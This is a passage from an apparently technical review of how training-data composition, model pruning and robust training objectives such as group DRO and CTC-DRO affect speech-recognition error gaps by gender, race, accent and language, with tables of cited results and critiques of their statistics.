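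ElGhazaly and colleagues report one figure per share, with no repeated runs or significance tests. All the figures come from the same 33 test speakers, who read 90 chapters. They conclude that 60–70% women is the best trade-off between accuracy and fairness, but the gap at 70% is no smaller than the one at 0%, and the low overall WER at 70% could be due to chance. They found no differences between the training sets in text difficulty or similarity to the test text that could explain the results. They suggest that balanced sets do better because they cover a wider range of pitch, but that doesn't fit their figures well, since overall WER was higher with equal shares (8.72%) than with no women (8.45%) or no men (8.56%).

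### Why pre-training weakens the test

A Whisper model fine-tuned on 0% women has still learned from women's speech. Suppose engineers pre-train a model on H hours of speech, with women supplying a share p, and fine-tune it on F hours with a share s. Women's share of everything the model has learned from is

$$\frac{Hp + Fs}{H + F}$$

If a model is pretrained on 100 times as many hours of speech as it is fine-tuned on, raising women's share of the fine-tuning speech from 0% to 100% raises their share of all the training speech by only about one percentage point. Fine-tuning has more influence per hour because it comes last, but the pretrained model already recognises both women's and men's speech. Women's share of Whisper's pretraining speech is not public.

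In Sokolov and Savchenko's experiments, training from scratch on one gender instead of the other changed WERs by up to 4.2 points. Fine-tuning a recogniser already trained on everyone on just one gender changed WERs by at most 0.2 points for either gender in any test or development set. For example, fine-tuning on men alone lowered men's WER in test-other from 11.2% to 11.0% and raised women's from 9.3% to 9.4%. The recogniser had already been trained on the same recordings, which probably made the effect even smaller. But the effect was also small with a separate set of recordings by non-native speakers, where fine-tuning on one gender lowered that gender's WER by 0.1 to 0.3 points compared with fine-tuning on both.

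An experiment like the one with Whisper can therefore show whether the gender balance of a fine-tuning set matters much for a model that already works, but not what would happen if women were scarce in all of the training data.

### Gender in the pre-training data

Other researchers have varied women's share of the pre-training data and kept the later, transcribed data fixed. In *A Study of Gender Impact in Self-supervised Models for Speech-to-Text Systems* (2022), Boito and colleagues pre-trained two French versions of wav2vec 2.0, a network that learns from audio without transcripts. One learned from 1,041 hours of women's speech and the other from 1,006 hours of men's. They compared these with an existing model pre-trained on about 1,100 hours, split almost equally between women's and men's speech. They built recognisers from all three models using the same 68 hours of transcribed talks,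 half by women and half by men.

| Pre-training speech | Frozen: women's WER | Frozen: men's WER | Fine-tuned: women's WER | Fine-tuned: men's WER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women only | 22.3% | 25.7% | 17.7% | 20.9% |
| Men only | 23.4% | 25.4% | 18.5% | 21.0% |
| Nearly equal | 22.9% | 25.9% | 13.0% | 15.3% |

In the "frozen" recognisers, the pre-trained network stayed fixed and only supplied features, while in the others it was trained further on the transcribed speech. Women had a lower WER than men in every case, even when the pre-training data included no women's speech. Switching that data from women's to men's speech raised women's WER by about one point and hardly affected men's.

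The model pre-trained on nearly equal amounts of women's and men's speech was about five points better for both genders after fine-tuning. Boito and colleagues take this as evidence that balanced pre-training gives a better starting point. They stopped the single-gender models after 125,000 updates because training became unstable, while the balanced model was trained for 200,000. They argue that the models are comparable because the single-gender ones had reached a lower loss, but the shorter training might explain part of the difference.

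The test set has four women and six men, with about an hour and a half of speech in total, and each figure comes from one run. The consistent advantage for women could therefore reflect a few clear speakers. In a separate test, the researchers used the frozen models to translate the same ten people's talks. With every pre-trained model, women's talks scored better than men's when translated into English and worse when translated into Portuguese.

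In *Don't speak too fast*, Meng, Chou and colleagues (2021) pre-trained two kinds of network on 100 hours of LibriSpeech at seven ratios of women to men, drawing at least three random samples for each ratio. They tested how well a simple linear model could perform five tasks using the networks' output. The task closest to speech recognition was identifying phonemes, the individual sounds of speech. Most of the worst results came from networks pre-trained on only one gender. For one of the two kinds of network, phoneme recognition got worse for each gender as its share of the training speech fell. But including 10–20% of speech from the missing gender largely closed the gap, and some unbalanced sets did at least as well as balanced ones. The phoneme error rates were around 50%, so these results may not carry over to a good recogniser.

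Results from large multilingual models also suggest that training mostly on male speech does not necessarily produce a gender gap. *Scaling Speech Technology to 1,000+ Languages* describes recognisers that Meta trained on recordings of religious texts, where most speakers appear to be male.

This 2023 study compared errors by gender in 27 languages, using other recordings with at least 50 samples from each gender. The average character error rate was very similar for women and men. Men had the higher rate in 14 languages and women in 13, sometimes by a wide margin. Models trained on general-purpose recordings showed much the same pattern, which again suggests that the differences come from the test speakers. The study was not a controlled experiment, because it did not vary women's share of the training speech.

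### Other speech classifiers

Researchers have found clearer effects of gender shares in tasks that classify recordings. In *What You Train Is What You Get*, Fursule, Nallaguntla and colleagues (2026) trained 384 classifiers to tell genuine speech from artificial speech, using nine mixes of women's and men's recordings. They measured the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the setting where false alarms and misses are equally common. It was higher for the under-represented gender, whether women or men, for 31 of the 32 methods of faking speech.

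Training on equal shares of women's and men's speech nearly removed the gap for classifiers that used a spectrogram, a picture of the sound's frequencies over time, but most of the gap remained for classifiers that used WavLM, a pre-trained network. Fursule and colleagues suggest that WavLM had already learned differences between the genders from its own training data. The study's training and test sets may share speakers, so the classifiers could have benefited from recognising individual voices.

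*DeepFense* (2026) reports a similar reversal between two existing collections. Five detector designs all did worse on women when trained on one collection and worse on men when trained on the other, in which about 81% of the recordings were of women. The collections probably differ in other ways, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment that changes only women's share of the recordings.

Lin, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *EMO-Debias*, tested classifiers that identify emotions in speech at gender ratios from 1:1 to 1:40. The gap between women and men in how often the classifier detected an emotion that was present rose from 0.08 to 0.21 on one dataset and from 0.10 to 0.31 on another. But the researchers made women the minority for only some emotions, such as anger, and the majority for others, such as sadness. This created a spurious correlation between gender and emotion, like the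 one between gender and hair colour in the CelebA experiments. A transcript has no comparable link to the speaker's gender, so these gaps are weak evidence about speech recognition.

### Which mechanisms fit the results

Sokolov and Savchenko found that adding 465 hours of women's speech to 496 hours of men's cut men's WER from 7.4% to 4.0% on test-clean and from 17.4% to 11.2% on test-other. If women and men competed for the same parameters, the added speech should have made the recogniser worse for men. In the Vietnamese experiment, replacing half of the men with women did raise men's WER by 0.8 points, but it also halved the amount of men's speech, so a shortage of men's speech could explain the increase equally well.

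Scarcity fits the recogniser results better, provided that each gender also learns from the other. The diminishing returns in the scaling model of Rolf and colleagues would produce large losses when a gender is missing and small changes between 30% and 70%, as Garnerin and colleagues found. Their figures even allow a rough estimate. Between those two shares, the number of books read by women rose from 1,145 to 2,671 while the total stayed the same, and women's WER fell by 1.3 points. If the part of the error that depends on women's own examples is inversely proportional to their number, call it a/n, then

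$$a\left(\frac{1}{1145} - \frac{1}{2671}\right) = 1.3$$

and a/1145 is about 2.3. Only about 2.3 of the 10.9 points of error at the 30% share would then come from having too few women. The same calculation for men gives zero, because their WER was 8.3% at both shares. Since the draw of speakers alone can change WER by more than this, both estimates are very uncertain.

Some gaps don't depend on women's share of the training speech, as one would expect if some people's speech or recordings are harder to transcribe. In the French pre-training study, results were still better for women after pre-training on men's speech alone. On LibriSpeech, the same recogniser did better for women on one test set and for men on the other.

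The scaling model predicts the steepest change when women's share is very small, but none of the experiments that trained a recogniser from scratch used a share between 0% and 30%, a range that includes the 23% in the French broadcast data. None of them tested whether recognisers learn the scarcer gender late in training, either. Sokolov and Savchenko saved a copy of their model after each of 100 passes through the data, which would have allowed such a test, but they didn't report how women's and men's error rates changed from pass to pass.

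## Tests of newer recognisers by gender, race and accent

Newer recognisers learn from far more speech than those in most of the experiments above. OpenAI trained Whisper on 680,000 hours, about 700 times as much as LibriSpeech contains. Tests of such models show no general disadvantage for women, and in English men more often have the higher error rate. Gaps between racial groups are more consistent, with Black speakers usually having the highest WER. Few of these tests can link a gap to a group's share of the training data, because developers rarely publish that share.

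### Nineteen languages

Attanasio, Savoldi and colleagues made the widest comparison across languages for *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles*. They tested Whisper and SeamlessM4T, a multilingual model from Meta, on three collections of speech. Common Voice and Fleurs contain sentences read aloud, in 19 of the languages they hold, and VoxPopuli contains political speeches, in 11 of the same languages. The researchers measured the gap as a percentage of men's error rate:

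$$E = 100 \times \frac{\text{WER}_{\text{women}} - \text{WER}_{\text{men}}}{\text{WER}_{\text{men}}}$$

A positive value means more errors for women. The sign varied with the language, dataset and model. On average, both models did better on women's speech in Fleurs and VoxPopuli. Gaps varied most on Common Voice, with wide gaps in both directions. They were smaller on VoxPopuli, although its speech is more spontaneous than read speech.

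The researchers report these gaps as statistically significant, but with their test even a tiny gap can come out as significant. They drew 1,000 random samples of recordings from each gender and ran a t-test on the 1,000 pairs of results. Drawing more samples shrinks the standard error without adding any speakers. A good deal of the variation between languages may therefore be due to chance.

Pitch, loudness and speaking rate explained little of why the gender gap varied between languages. Most of these differed between women and men in most languages, but on average they accounted for only 24% of the variation in the gap. Three unrelated predictors would account for about 17% among 19 languages by chance. The gap correlated strongly with pitch in one case, SeamlessM4T on VoxPopuli. The words people used, including how many names they mentioned, explained even less.

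A gap in average WER also doesn't show how many people get a usable transcript. Attanasio and colleagues give the example of a user who can't work with a WER above 20%. On Fleurs' Arabic recordings, Whisper's WER exceeds that limit for about 40% of women's recordings and half of men's. With a limit of 40% WER, the difference disappears. In Dutch, the shares for women and men are about equal at the 20% limit.

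Common Voice also lets people choose a gender label other than female or male. The researchers compared this group with men in five languages:

| Language | Whisper: WER relative to men's | SeamlessM4T: WER relative to men's |
|---|---|---|
| Catalan | +4.7% | +52.8% |
| German | +37.2% | +17.2% |
| English | 0.0% | +38.7% |
| Spanish | −2.0% | +11.4% |
| French | +5.2% | −0.5% |

The group had a higher WER than men in seven of the ten comparisons, often by a wide margin. *Twists, Humps, and Pebbles* states that models never favour these speakers, but they did so slightly in two comparisons. The samples are tiny, from 8 recordings in Catalan to 86 in Spanish. One person with a poor microphone could produce the whole Catalan gap, and its size differs widely between the two models.

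### Gender in Whisper's internal representation

Attanasio and colleagues also trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to distinguish women's voices from men's using the output of Whisper's encoder on Common Voice recordings. The probes generally worked well, though better in some languages than others.

Across the 19 languages, the probes' success correlated at −0.65 with the gender gap, so women's WER tended to be lower relative to men's where the probes worked better. The strength of this correlation is uncertain because there are so few languages (95% interval about −0.85 to −0.28). The probes' success was almost unrelated to women's or men's error rates taken separately.

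This result fits Singh and colleagues' theorem that average-loss training does no avoidable harm to a group that a flexible model can identify. If women were scarce in Whisper's training data, accuracy for them would suffer most in the languages where Whisper separates women's and men's voices poorly. But better separation should then move the gap towards whatever difference noise or scarcity still causes. The theorem doesn't predict that women would overtake men, as they did in some languages. A third factor, such as each language's recording quality, could also affect both the probes and the gap.

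The researchers suggest that removing gender information from the representation might reduce disparities. If the correlation is causal, removing it would raise women's errors relative to men's. That would narrow the gap in languages where women do better and widen it where men do.

### Opposite results from the same recognisers

Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on two collections of English speech. Their results show that a gender gap can depend heavily on the test recordings.

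| Recogniser | Common Voice: women | Common Voice: men | Fair-Speech: women | Fair-Speech: men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wav2Vec2-large | 26.9% | 24.5% | 27.5% | 37.9% |
| Whisper-small | 18.3% | 17.5% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| Whisper-medium | 13.7% | 13.0% | 7.4% | 10.5% |
| Whisper-large-v3 | 11.1% | 11.1% | 6.8% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-ASR-0.6B | 11.0% | 10.6% | 3.6% | 8.8% |
| Qwen3-ASR-1.7B | 8.0% | 8.0% | 3.1% | 6.8% |
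| Canary-Qwen-2.5B | 8.6% | 7.7% | 4.6% | 9.1% |
| Granite-Speech-2B | 10.7% | 10.3% | 7.3% | 11.2% |
| Granite-Speech-8B | 11.0% | 10.7% | 6.4% | 10.1% |

On Common Voice, WER was slightly higher for women with seven of the nine recognisers and equal for women and men with the other two. The max/min ratio was never above 1.12. On Fair-Speech, WER was higher for men with all nine, and the ratio ranged from 1.33 to 2.42. Women's share of the training data can't explain why the gap changes direction between datasets for the same recogniser.

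Ginjala and colleagues think acoustic differences show up in Fair-Speech but are hidden in Common Voice because everyone in Fair-Speech reads from the same prompts. Varied sentences do make a comparison noisier, but Common Voice's test set has about 16,400 recordings, so random differences between sentences should largely average out unless women happened to read easier ones. The explanation also doesn't account for who the speakers are.

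### How much of the Fair-Speech gap is due to ethnicity

Men in Fair-Speech are far more likely than women to be African American, and Black speakers have the highest WER with every recogniser in the table, so gender and ethnicity are confounded. Ginjala and colleagues analysed the two separately and did not compare Black women with Black men. They did notice a similar problem with first language. Native English speakers had a higher WER than most others, which the researchers attribute to the large number of Black and Native American speakers in that group.

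The published figures allow a rough estimate of how much ethnicity could matter. Suppose women and men of the same ethnicity had equal error rates. The gender gap would then come only from the difference in the share of each gender's recordings made by Black speakers, $p_{\text{men}} - p_{\text{women}}$:

$$\text{gap} = (p_{\text{men}} - p_{\text{women}})\,(\text{WER}_{\text{Black}} - \text{WER}_{\text{other}})$$

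Qwen3-ASR-1.7B had a WER of 8.45% for Black speakers and an average of about 3.1% for everyone else. *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness* (Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar, 2026) reports that Fair-Speech has 12,035 recordings by men and 14,382 by women, and that Black speakers made 7,799 of the total. If men made three quarters of those 7,799, Black speakers would account for 49% of men's recordings and 14% of women's. That difference alone would make men's WER about 1.9 points higher than women's, about half of the 3.7-point gap that Ginjala and colleagues measured.

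Even if all the Black speakers' recordings came from men, the formula would give only about 3.5 points, though differences among the other ethnic groups could add a little. Ethnicity could therefore explain much of men's higher WER on Fair-Speech, but all of it only if hardly any Black women took part.

### Women and men who speak the same dialect

Comparing women and men within one ethnic group avoids this problem. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English*, Mojarad and Tang (2026) tested five recognisers on interviews with 113 African American men and 110 African American women. The recognisers included two versions of wav2vec 2.0 and the smallest English version of Whisper. The interviews come from CORAAL, a corpus of African American speech from eight collections across the United States.

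Men had a higher word error rate (WER) in every analysis with every recogniser, by 1.6 to 7.2 percentage points. The difference was statistically significant in 18 of 25 comparisons, though many of the comparisons use the same recordings. The racial mix of the speakers can't have caused this gap. The gap supports the view that ethnicity explains only part of the difference on Fair-Speech, but none of the five recognisers is a large recent model.

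Mojarad and Tang mainly studied how two features of African American English affect recognition. One is the omission of "is" or "are", as in "She happy". Phrases with this omission had a WER 9.7 to 13.6 points higher than phrases that included the verb. The other is the shortening of final consonants, as in "tes'" for "test", which mostly affected recognition of the word itself. Men still had a higher WER after the researchers allowed for these features. The researchers marked only these two, so the men may have used other dialect features more often.

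Harris, Mgbahurike and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling Gender and Dialect Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, also found that men's WER was higher than women's, by 5 to 10 points with each of eight models, in a sample of 800 CORAAL recordings. Both studies use CORAAL, so they are not independent evidence about African American speakers in general.

Harris and colleagues also collected 13 hours of podcasts in four kinds of American English. These are the results for Whisper-medium, which had the lowest overall WER:

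| Dialect | Women's WER | Men's WER |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 20.0% | 17.9% |
| African American English | 16.6% | 35.3% |
| Chicano English | 27.5% | 44.7% |
| Spanglish | 26.0% | 58.0% |

All eight models recognised men better than women in Standard American English, but women better than men in the other three dialects. A single gender gap calculated across all four dialects would hide this reversal, and the gap's size and direction would depend on how many speakers of each dialect were in the sample.

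The figures for the three minority dialects are uncertain because each comes from only nine or ten speakers or podcasts. Annotators also marked code-switching, or moving between language varieties, in 87% of the samples from women who spoke African American English and in none of the men's. Women who switched into Standard English for part of a podcast would probably be easier to recognise. But women who didn't switch still had a much lower WER than men.

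Some of the men's highest error rates probably arise because Whisper sometimes repeats a word many times, and every repetition counts as an insertion. In one podcast, the smallest English model repeated "Yeah, yeah" more than 30 times. With that model, the average WER for men speaking Spanglish was 171%. A few such failures can greatly raise an average, especially with so few speakers.

### TED talks on seven platforms

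The largest test of commercial products by number of speakers used 194 hours of TED talks, one each from 548 men and 298 women. Starting in March 2022, Dubois, Holliday and colleagues played or uploaded the talks to seven products for *Fair or Fare?*. Three were video services (YouTube, Facebook and Microsoft Stream), and four were meeting services (Zoom, BlueJeans, Webex and Google Meet).

The average WER was 7.6% for men and 5.9% for women. It was higher for men on every platform, with gaps ranging from 1.1 points on Webex to 2.7 on Google Meet. The difference remained when the researchers allowed for race, first language and speaking rate. The sample-size formula given earlier implies that a study with this many speakers could reliably detect a gap as small as a fifth of the standard deviation between speakers. Most of the earlier studies could detect only gaps several times as large.

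YouTube's captions had an error rate 2.1 points lower for women than for men, whereas Tatman's 2017 study had found more errors for women on the same service. YouTube told Dubois and colleagues that their results matched its own internal tests. The older result is therefore a poor guide to YouTube's later captions. The two studies don't prove that the gap reversed over time, though, because Tatman scored lists of unrelated words, while the later study used rehearsed TED talks.

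After allowing for gender, Dubois and colleagues found slightly more errors for higher voices, so women's generally higher pitch doesn't explain their advantage. They suggest that women may speak more carefully on stage, much as Adda-Decker and Lamel had proposed for broadcasts. Dubois and colleagues assigned gender mainly from the pronouns on speakers' Wikipedia pages, so some labels may be wrong.

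Tests on clean recordings like these may also miss a disadvantage for women. Lin and colleagues cite evidence that telephone codecs, the software that compresses a voice for a phone call, degrade women's speech more than men's. A recogniser could therefore be more accurate for women than for men in a lecture but less accurate for women on a poor phone line, whatever their share of its training data.

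### Race and first language

The best-known figures on race come from a 2020 study by Koenecke and colleagues. They tested five commercial recognisers and found an average WER of 35% for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, as Kolluri and colleagues report. The gap persisted when they compared Black and white speakers saying identical phrases, so differences in vocabulary and grammar can't be the whole cause. Dubois and colleagues list the study among those that found more errors for men, contrary to the usual account.

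The racial gap remains in newer models. Ginjala and colleagues tested nine recognisers on speakers from seven ethnic groups, and all nine had their highest WER for Black speakers. The difference between Black and white speakers was clear for every recogniser except Whisper-large-v3, which had a WER of 10.2% for Black speakers and 9.4% for white speakers.

Five of the nine recognisers use a large language model to produce the text. The racial gap was not consistently wider with these five, although Ginjala and colleagues had expected it to be because large language models learn mostly from standard written English. Black speakers' WER ranged from 8.5% to 13.4% with these five and from 10.2% to 18.6% with the three Whisper models.

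Scarcity of training data is a plausible cause of these gaps, though the figures don't prove it. Mojarad and Tang cite estimates that African American English makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of documents in open text collections used to train language models, but the share of African American speech in a recogniser's training data could be different. Group share alone also doesn't easily explain the results for white speakers. With all three Whisper models, their WER was the second highest of the seven groups and two to three times that of Asian speakers. This would be surprising if white Americans supplied most of the English speech in Whisper's training data, unless other differences, such as age, affected the result.

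The TED study is an exception. It found no significant difference by race on any of the seven platforms. It had 77 Black and 651 white speakers, enough to detect a gap of about a third of the standard deviation between speakers. A gap as large in relative terms as the one Koenecke and colleagues found would probably have shown up. Dubois and colleagues suggest that the speakers' race made no significant difference because prominent people giving rehearsed lectures tend to avoid non-standard forms. The result is therefore weak evidence about ordinary conversation.

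YouTube and Webex did make more errors in the TED talks when the speaker's first language wasn't English. WER was 7.1% for these speakers and 5.1% for the others on YouTube, and 15.0% and 11.5% on Webex. Dubois and colleagues suggest that developers had too little speech from second-language speakers, but they couldn't inspect the training data.

### Accent gaps over time

*Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 recognisers released between 2021 and 2025 on eight collections of accented English, and found that the gap between mainstream American English and minority accents did not reliably shrink. From one generation of a system to the next, WER for a minority accent sometimes rose by as much as 65 percentage points. If scarcity were the main problem, one might expect accent gaps to shrink as developers collect more speech.

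A larger dataset doesn't necessarily give each accent a larger share, so these results don't rule out under-representation as a cause. Balancing the shares may not be enough either. Mojarad and Tang cite an Irish study in which recognisers trained on balanced data still performed unequally across dialects. In their own tests, larger models or more training data lowered WER overall but didn't consistently reduce the extra errors linked to the two dialect features.

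A recogniser's design can also produce an accent gap. In tests by Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper-large-v3 inserted 495 words that nobody had said into its transcripts of 511 recordings of Indian-accented English. Over 40% of these came from repetition loops. With American and Canadian accents, it inserted words about as rarely as other models did. All five recognisers with a large language model inserted far fewer words on the Indian-accented recordings.

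Adding silence to recordings can change which accent has the highest WER. When the researchers added silence equal to a quarter of each recording's length, Whisper-small's WER roughly quadrupled for African accents but barely changed for Canadian accents, and the max/min ratio rose from 3.2 to 15. When they added much longer silences for Whisper-large-v3, its WER fell from 19.2% to 14.5% for Indian accents but rose from 7.7% to 30.4% for accents from England. The models weren't retrained, so these changes can't reflect a change in any group's share of the training data.

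### Choosing a recogniser by its average error

Engineers use average error to choose between finished models as well as to train them. On Common Voice, Whisper-large-v3 is the better choice by this measure, with an overall WER of 11.0% compared with 12.6% for Whisper-medium. But for speakers with an Indian accent it was clearly worse, at 19.0% compared with 13.2%.

Kolluri and colleagues studied this problem in pruning, the removal of parts of a model so that it needs less computation to run. Their recogniser joined Whisper's encoder to a language model through a small connecting network. They removed the encoder's top layers two at a time and retrained the connecting network after each cut, using 100 hours of English from Common Voice. They tested each version on Fair-Speech.

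| Layers removed (of 32) | Overall WER | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Gap (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 | 2.10 |
| 6 | 32.0% | 42.8% | 22.2% | 20.6 | 1.93 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 | 1.92 |

Removing two layers made the recogniser smaller and slightly more accurate overall, but less accurate for Black speakers. Overall WER is a weighted sum of the groups' WERs, just as average loss is a weighted sum of their losses. Black speakers made about 30% of the recordings, so the 0.9-point rise in their WER added roughly 0.3 points to the overall figure. Native American speakers made 17% of the recordings, and their WER fell by 2.5 points, which lowered the overall figure by about 0.4 points. Smaller improvements for most of the other groups accounted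 for the rest of the fall.

Black speakers were the largest of the seven groups in this test set. An average can therefore hide harm even to a group that is well represented in the evaluation data, if the gains for other groups are larger. The study did not measure Black speakers' share of the training speech.

The first cut lowered WER overall and raised it for Black speakers, each by less than a point. Kolluri and colleagues report p-values of 0.038 for the overall decrease and 0.009 for Black speakers' increase. Their test resampled recordings instead of people, so it probably overstates the certainty. Each version was also trained only once, so the test can't show whether another training run would give the same result. The growth of the gap over all four cuts is much larger and more convincing.

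Removing layers also widened the gender gap. Men's WER was 3.3 points higher than women's before any layers were removed and 11.1 points higher after eight were removed. Men in Fair-Speech are more likely than women to be Black, so part of this increase may come from the growing racial gap.

Kolluri and colleagues then added LoRA, which adapts a language model by training a small number of extra parameters. In the unpruned model, this lowered WER from 27.2% to 24.4% for Black speakers and from 13.7% to 11.1% for Asian speakers. The researchers stress that the ratio of Black to Asian speakers' WER rose from 1.99 to 2.20, but the gap between them fell slightly, from 13.5 to 13.3 points. In the heavily pruned versions, both the ratio and the gap grew. With ten layers removed, LoRA lowered WER by 8.0 points for Asian speakers and 3.3 points for Black speakers.

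In some cases, the harm from pruning was also visible in the overall WER. The first pruning step raised overall WER by 2.3 and 10.8 points for two smaller versions of Whisper. On Common Voice's English recordings, the first pruning step on the large model raised WER overall and for every accent group the researchers compared. WER for Indian or South Asian accents was 1.42 times that for American accents before pruning and 1.39 times with eight layers removed, although the gap grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points.

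## Experiments that change the objective or the sampling in speech training

Researchers have tried to help speakers with high error rates by giving their errors more weight in training, adding recordings of similar people, or altering other recordings to resemble theirs. These methods often lower the target group's error rate, but that doesn't prove that scarce data caused the original gap. Some also narrow the gap partly by making recognition worse for the better-served group.

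### Why group DRO can fail on speech

Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group has the highest loss, so it works only if the groups' losses are comparable. Bartelds, Nandi and colleagues (2025), in *CTC-DRO*, show that this often isn't true of the CTC loss, used for recognisers that merge one output per frame into a transcript. Many output sequences give the same transcript. With five frames and a dash for the blank, "n n – o o" and "– n o – –" both become "no". The loss adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that give the right transcript:

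$$L = -\log \sum_{Z \in A(X,Y)}\ \prod_{d=1}^{D} p(z_d \mid X)$$

Here A(X, Y) is the set of sequences that turn recording X into transcript Y, D is the number of frames and $z_d$ is the output for frame d. Each extra frame multiplies a sequence's probability by another number below 1. A longer recording also has more valid sequences, but their number usually grows more slowly than their probabilities shrink, so the loss tends to rise with length.

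Suppose a recogniser gives the correct output a probability of 0.99 in every frame, there are 50 frames a second, and one sequence of outputs accounts for nearly all the probability. The loss is then about 2 for a 4-second recording and about 6 for a 12-second recording, although the recogniser is equally accurate on both.

Group DRO's weights grow exponentially with the loss, so a constant difference in loss between two groups makes the ratio of their weights grow with every update. With a step size of 0.001, if the loss stays at 6 for the group with longer recordings and at 2 for the other, the first group would have about 55 times the other's weight after 1,000 updates. Noisy recordings can have a similar effect, because training can't remove all of their loss. In experiments by Bartelds and colleagues, group DRO gave extra weight to Spanish, which had many long recordings, even though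 it was one of the best-recognised languages.

Dividing each recording's loss by its length made group DRO worse. On one set of six languages, the highest error rate for any language rose from 86.6% to 91.5% when the researchers divided by the number of frames, and to 170.7% when they divided by the length of the transcript. They explain that dividing the loss also shrinks the recording's gradient, so the model learns less from long recordings, which contain the most information.

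### How CTC-DRO sets the weights

CTC-DRO makes the losses more comparable by building each batch from about 50 seconds of audio in a single language. A batch might contain ten 5-second recordings or four 12-second ones. The method adds up the losses within each batch and updates the languages' weights only after processing at least one batch from every language.

It also slows the growth of weights that are already large:

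$$q_g \leftarrow \frac{q_g\, e^{\eta_q L_g/(q_g+\alpha)}}{\sum_{g'} q_{g'}\, e^{\eta_q L_{g'}/(q_{g'}+\alpha)}}$$

The constant α controls this smoothing. Under ordinary group DRO with fixed losses, the group with the highest loss eventually gets all the weight. Under the new rule, the weights settle where $q_g + \alpha$ is proportional to $L_g$, as long as every weight stays above zero. If one of six groups has a loss of 2 and the others have a loss of 1, an α of 0.1 gives the first group 36% of the weight and the others 13% each. An α of 0.5 gives the first group 64%, and an α of 1 gives it all the weight.

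### Results by language

Bartelds and colleagues fine-tuned two pre-trained multilingual models, XLS-R and MMS, on five sets of six languages, with one hour of training speech per language. They measured errors per character instead of per word. These are the results for the set with the largest improvement:

| Language | Mean recording length | XLS-R: ERM | XLS-R: group DRO | XLS-R: CTC-DRO | MMS: ERM | MMS: group DRO | MMS: CTC-DRO |
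|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 4.8 s | 4.8% | 29.1% | 5.7% | 5.4% | 27.6% | 10.9% |
| English | 5.0 s | 9.2% | 26.8% | 9.6% | 11.1% | 27.0% | 15.4% |
| Hebrew | 10.2 s | 33.2% | 46.1% | 38.6% | 30.2% | 32.6% | 39.2% |
| Russian | 10.8 s | 10.5% | 16.5% | 10.1% | 12.0% | 17.6% | 13.2% |
| Spanish | 11.1 s | 7.1% | 9.3% | 7.3% | 7.2% | 8.4% | 9.3% |
| Japanese | 11.5 s | 114.8% | 92.9% | 71.5% | 90.0% | 62.2% | 57.5% |
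| Average | | 29.9% | 36.8% | 23.8% | 26.0% | 29.2% | 24.3% |

Group DRO harmed German and English most, the two languages with the shortest recordings, as the explanation based on length predicts. CTC-DRO avoided most of that harm and greatly reduced the error rate for Japanese, but more than half the characters in the Japanese transcripts were still wrong, which leaves them useless. With MMS, Japanese improved but all five other languages got worse, and German's error rate doubled.

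The researchers also repeated the experiment on two of the sets with all the available training data, for 14 comparisons in total. CTC-DRO lowered the worst language's error rate in all 14 and the average in 13. Group DRO raised the worst language's error rate in seven and the average in all 14. CTC-DRO's largest relative improvement was for Cantonese, where the error rate fell from 97.2% to 51.4%.

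Not all of these gains are reliable. When Bartelds and colleagues repeated the experiments on the two sets with the smallest gains using four random seeds, CTC-DRO had no consistent advantage on one of them. With XLS-R on that set, CTC-DRO's error rate on the worst language averaged 1.5 points higher than ERM's. They also tried six combinations of settings for CTC-DRO and chose the one that did best on the worst language in separate development data, while for ERM they tuned only the learning rate. Idrissi and colleagues' image experiments showed how much ERM can gain from that kind of selection.

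In the main experiments every language had an hour of training speech, so none was under-represented in the fine-tuning data. CTC-DRO can therefore narrow a gap that unequal shares of that data did not cause. (The languages' shares of the earlier pre-training data did differ.)

The larger training sets give better evidence about the effect of a language's share of the training data. Min Nan, a Chinese language, had only one source of recordings, while the five other languages in its set gained more recordings. Under ERM, Min Nan's error rate rose from 60.8% to 67.5% with MMS and from 60.8% to 78.3% with XLS-R. Such a rise would be expected if the languages compete for shared parameters. But each figure comes from a single run, and in the repeated runs on the smaller version of this set, XLS-R's worst-language error rate had a standard deviation of 15 points.

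### Group DRO on English accents

In *Towards Fair ASR For Second Language Speakers Using Fairness Prompted Finetuning*, Swain, Maji and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Whisper and SeamlessM4T on recorded conversations in 26 accents of English, using small added modules called adapters. They tested ordinary group DRO and a combined objective that adds the average loss, the group DRO loss and two penalties meant to discourage spurious correlations. In this table, "average" is the mean of the 26 accents' WERs, and "gap" is the highest minus the lowest in percentage points.

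| Model | ERM: average | ERM: gap | Group DRO: average | Group DRO: gap | Combined: average | Combined: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-large | 26.7% | 30.1 | 33.3% | 37.6 | 24.1% | 30.8 |
| Whisper-medium | 31.8% | 47.6 | 38.2% | 48.3 | 28.2% | 35.3 |
| Whisper-small | 32.9% | 39.4 | 38.3% | 41.9 | 30.3% | 45.1 |
| Whisper-base | 38.7% | 47.9 | 44.3% | 43.0 | 33.7% | 59.8 |
| Whisper-tiny | 48.9% | 54.1 | 51.4% | 56.9 | 41.0% | 57.8 |
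| SeamlessM4T-large | 29.4% | 43.3 | 28.1% | 36.0 | 27.1% | 37.6 |
| SeamlessM4T-medium | 40.5% | 50.8 | 26.8% | 38.2 | 29.0% | 29.0 |

Group DRO gave a worse average than ERM with all five Whisper models and a wider gap with four of them, but it improved both measures with SeamlessM4T. Neither family was trained with CTC here, so the problem with CTC doesn't explain the difference. The ERM run for SeamlessM4T-medium may have gone badly. Its WER was 11 points above the larger model's, while the two models were about equal under group DRO.

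The combined objective had a lower average WER than ERM in all seven cases, but a smaller gap between the best and worst accents in only three. Much of the benefit came from ordinary fine-tuning with ERM, which cut Whisper-large's average WER from 58.3% to 26.7% and its gap from 114 to 30 points. The whole corpus has only 40 hours of speech across 26 accents, so the gap can depend on a few speakers.

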